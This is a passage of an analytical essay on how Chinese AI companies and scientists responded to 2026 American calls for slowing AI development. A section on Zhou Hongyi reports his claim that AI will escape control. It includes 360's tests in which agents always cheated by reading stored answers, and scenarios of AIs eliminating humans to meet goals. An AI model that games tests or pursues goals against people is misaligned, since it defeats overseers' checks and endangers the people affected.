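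Rules can also favour large companies without slowing anyone down. Liu Dian of Fudan University told Global Times that established leaders can absorb the cost of stricter tests and outside audits, while smaller companies would struggle. If such checks cost $20 million a year, for example, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earned $20 billion, but nearly a fifth of the roughly $104 million that Zhipu earned in 2025.

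These criticisms of the proposal are fair, but they do not address the worry behind it. A slowdown could be unfair to the companies that are behind and still prevent a disaster. In the posts that Exame reports, the three engineers argued about who would bear the burden of avoiding the danger, and none of them said it was imaginary.

Global Times went further and questioned the Americans' sincerity. Its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) points out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after Reuters disclosed Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion in a stock market listing, and that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. The second criticism weakened later in the year. By early December, both Amodei and Altman said that their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said that this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage, according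 to The Free Press Journal. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim.

Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Society told Global Times that when people believe AI will decide the fate of nations or civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its political importance and valuation. The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile* quotes him. If he is right, talk of catastrophe is profitable, and Chinese founders should be tempted to try it too. They haven't, which suggests that either the reward exists only in the United States or something other than commerce holds them back.

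### DeepSeek's engineer

The DeepSeek engineer who distrusted Anthropic and OpenAI had worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models. He doubted that the two companies would keep AI open and affordable. This is closer to a commercial reason than the other engineers' complaints, because DeepSeek offers its customers openness and low prices. Outsiders share his concern. According to Global Times, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed possible American restrictions on Chinese open models.

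The distrust also has a history. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, to train their own systems on the answers. The NDTV Profit article that reports the engineer's remark also mentions the accusation. The engineer and Ronny He both worked for accused companies, so they might have doubted any proposal from Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

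NDTV Profit does not name the engineer. He may be Liu Shengyu, whose WeChat post about a brutal arms race spread widely that month, or one of Liu's colleagues.

### Eric Xu's answer

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, was the most senior person from the nine companies who is known to have addressed the calls. He did so on 17 September at Huawei's Connect conference in Shanghai, in answer to reporters' questions. He said the leading American companies have so much computing power that "maybe only they themselves know" how advanced their models are. They might therefore see a kind of risk that Chinese developers cannot, and for that reason he thought the Chinese might need to speed up. His remarks appear in *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, a Reuters report published by The Standard.

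Huawei published its own record of the session on 5 October, nearly three weeks after it took place, which suggests that the company stood by Xu's answer. According to IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, Xu also said that most Chinese models are open, so anyone can follow their progress, and that companies must at least make sure AI is used for good.

*L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques* (Hall, Pan and Baptista), a longer French version of the Reuters report, describes Chinese commentators who saw the slowdown as an attempt to hold back competitors. Unlike state media, Xu accused nobody, and he allowed that the Americans might really have seen something frightening. His words fit the explanation that executives are quiet because they think the danger is distant. Fear of officials does not easily explain what he said, since the safe answer was to call the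 Americans self-serving. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Oxford researcher agreed with Xu's premise.

Xu's advice is harder to defend than his premise. If Chinese developers must reach the dangerous level before they can perceive the danger, they will have no safety margin when they discover it. This is tolerable only if the first signs are mild. Xu could say that they have been so far, since the incidents that preceded the American companies' alarm, such as the breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, did repairable damage.

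Huawei also had a commercial interest in telling Chinese companies to speed up, because it is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment needed to train advanced models, and faster development means more orders. However, Xu said on the same day that Huawei could not make enough of this equipment to meet demand in China, so it had little need to encourage more.

### What the other company heads did

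That month the BBC asked Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu and Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI for comment, and none of them replied. No chief executive of these companies is known to have answered Amodei in public by December, although Robin Li had an obvious opportunity on the APEC panel in November and talked about profits instead. Companies often ignore foreign broadcasters, so the failure to reply to the BBC is weak evidence by itself, and it fits all three explanations equally well.

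At Alibaba's annual conference on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, Eddie Wu announced a model of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, up to four times the size of the company's flagship, as a step towards superintelligence. He also said that the Qwen team had made "meaningful" progress in getting models to find their own weaknesses, run experiments and generate training data with little human involvement, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026). Amodei had named this kind of self-improvement as his first concern. In the parts of the speech that the press reported, Wu did not mention the calls for a slowdown.

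Wu predicted that machines would one day do more than 1,000 times as much thinking as all of humanity, up from less than 3 per cent now. He did not say who would be in charge then. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, opened the conference by saying the company wanted AI to move from technical breakthroughs to "value creation", according to JawaPos' *Alibaba Bangun Ekosistem AI dari Cip hingga Pusat Data untuk Kejar Superinteligensi* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post. Wu and Tsai described the same plan in different terms, and Alibaba's shares rose by 5.1 per cent that day. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Alibaba Unveils New Powerful Chip And Ambitious AI Model Plans* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasted the announcements with the American calls for a slowdown, which Wu apparently did not address.

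Zhipu had done something similar on 13 September, when it announced new funding and said it would spend 60 per cent of the money on its next model and on a system that can train itself completely. The week before, researchers including Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and engineers from ByteDance had submitted a paper describing five stages towards AI that improves its own code, according to Exame.

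These plans make it harder to believe that Xu's answer holds for the whole industry. If Alibaba and Zhipu really are getting models to improve themselves, they are already working on what frightened Amodei, even if at an earlier stage. They may have exaggerated their progress, since both were speaking to investors.

### Sixteen models in a month

Chinese developers, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, released 16 models in September, according to a Nikkei Asia count reported by NDTV Profit. Nikkei Asia took this as a sign that Chinese companies have little interest in slowing down. This is probably right, but the count doesn't prove it. Companies spend months preparing a model, so they must have planned most of these releases before 12 September. OpenAI also released a major model, GPT-6 Astra, at the start of that month, days before Altman endorsed the slowdown.

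Companies' announcements after the essay are better evidence. Wu had ten days to drop or soften his plans for a much bigger model and did not. But no Chinese company would have expected to gain from slowing down alone, so even a privately alarmed chief executive might have gone ahead.

### A founder who said it was inevitable

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, went much further than the head of any of the nine companies. In an interview published on 14 October by TMTPost, a Chinese technology outlet, he said that AI would certainly escape control and that the only question was how much harm it would do. TMTPost's *周鸿祎谈AI* (2026) gives his reasons at length.

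He began by saying that AI agents can press buttons and run a production line, whereas a chatbot that goes wrong gives a false answer. AI can now find weaknesses in software faster than people can, and developers can teach one agent a hacker's methods and then copy that agent a thousand times. If models also learn to improve themselves, they may change faster than people can understand, as viruses do.

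Zhou then explained why an AI would turn against people without being conscious or malicious. He said developers reward models for reaching goals in training, so the models learn to reach them by any means, and the moral training added afterwards fails when the goal is strong enough. In 360's own tests, he said, an agent that found the answers stored elsewhere on the disk always cheated. He recalled a story in which an AI told to make ballpoint pens runs out of materials and decides to eliminate the humans competing for them. He added that an AI asked to stop global warming might also decide to eliminate humans.

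This is a standard argument for catastrophic risk, and a Chinese founder made it on the record in Beijing. However, Zhou thought loss of control probably would not have such serious results today, though much of what now sounds like a story could come true in two or three years. His tests are also awkward for Xu, because they suggest that a Chinese company can already see an early form of the behaviour that worries the Americans.

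Zhou still criticized the American companies harshly, saying they were pressing the accelerator while shouting for the brakes and comparing them to a nuclear club hurrying to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. He suspected they also wanted Washington to punish China harder and slow its open models. But he disagreed with Chinese commentators who dismissed the whole subject as a trap to make China stop, because he thought the danger was real despite the Americans' tricks.

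Zhou therefore took the position that the official line had left open, and he had a business reason to do so. 360 sells defences against AI hackers and systems for supervising companies' AI agents, and Zhou said it does not compete in building foundation models. Customers' fear of AI is good for his business, whereas it might lose Alibaba customers. Investors may have reasoned the same way in September, when Chinese cybersecurity shares were rising, though the rally began before Amodei's essay.

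According to IT之家, Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip maker Nvidia, told an audience in September that nobody in China talks about AI doom. Huang sells chips to the industry and opposed the slowdown. Chinese scientists had already talked about AI doom before he said this, and after October a well-known company founder was also a counterexample.

### Sorting the reasons

The table sorts the six people connected with Chinese companies by the reasons they gave. "Official line" means the accusation that the Americans want to hold China back, or the government's usual wording about balancing development and safety. "Partly" marks a reason that someone mentioned but did not rely on.

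| Speaker | Revenue or applications | Fairness and rivalry | Distance from the frontier | Official line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Xuanming, Alibaba | no | yes | no | no |
| Lin Junyang, formerly Alibaba | no | yes | no | no |
| Ronny He, MiniMax | no | yes | no | partly |
| Unnamed engineer, DeepSeek | partly | yes | no | no |
| Eric Xu, Huawei | no | no | yes | partly |
| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | no | yes | no | yes |
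| **Clear cases** | **0** | **5** | **1** | **1** |

Nobody said that a slowdown would reduce sales or distract companies from useful products. This is limited evidence against commercial motives, because people seldom defend a position by saying that it makes them money, and because a company that is behind could gain a great deal from being allowed to catch up. It is stronger evidence against the application-first explanation. Zhang, Lin and He objected because a pause would keep them out of the race for the best model, which would have mattered much less to them if they thought products were more important than models.

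The engineers probably did not copy the official line either. Zhang wrote two days before the Global Times commentary, Lin and He wrote on the day it appeared, and the foreign ministry did not comment until the 14th. The engineers posted on X, which the authorities block in mainland China, so they were addressing foreigners. Officials and engineers could easily have made the same complaint independently, given what Amodei had asked Washington to do.

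Six people are a small sample, and journalists chose most of them because they said something sharp. An engineer who privately agreed with Amodei would have had little reason to post about it that week. Only Xu and Zhou Hongyi lead companies. The engineers who posted on X are not executives, and Lin no longer worked for Alibaba. Xu and Zhou both treated the danger as real, at least for the most advanced models, and neither wanted China to slow down.

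### The forum in Hong Kong

By December the Americans had published new essays. Amodei now proposed five principles for AI laws, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Senior Chinese scientists discussed the essays at a Hong Kong university's forum on AI governance. None of those quoted runs an AI company, so their remarks are evidence of what people could respectably say in China by then, but not of what chief executives believed.

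Gao Wen was the bluntest, saying that "development is paramount." He did not want regulators to hold back the whole field over any single worry, and he preferred to work on making systems trustworthy. Gong Ke wanted the pace of AI development to depend on evidence and the market rather than on powerful people with vested interests. He said AI is a system that engineers build, not a force of nature beyond anyone's control.

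Xue Lan, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not see a limit coming, which complicates Gong's view. Evidence that arrives only after a model has passed the limit comes too late to prevent the most serious failures. Engineers do build things they cannot fully predict, and many aviation rules came from crashes. Gong's proposal partly answers Xue's objection, because mandatory reports of small accidents would warn other companies before a large one.

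He also wanted Beijing and Washington to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report, so that the notification system they had announced in September could start working. The system's status was unclear by December, and the American treasury secretary and China's vice-premier do not seem to have met about it during the APEC summit in November.
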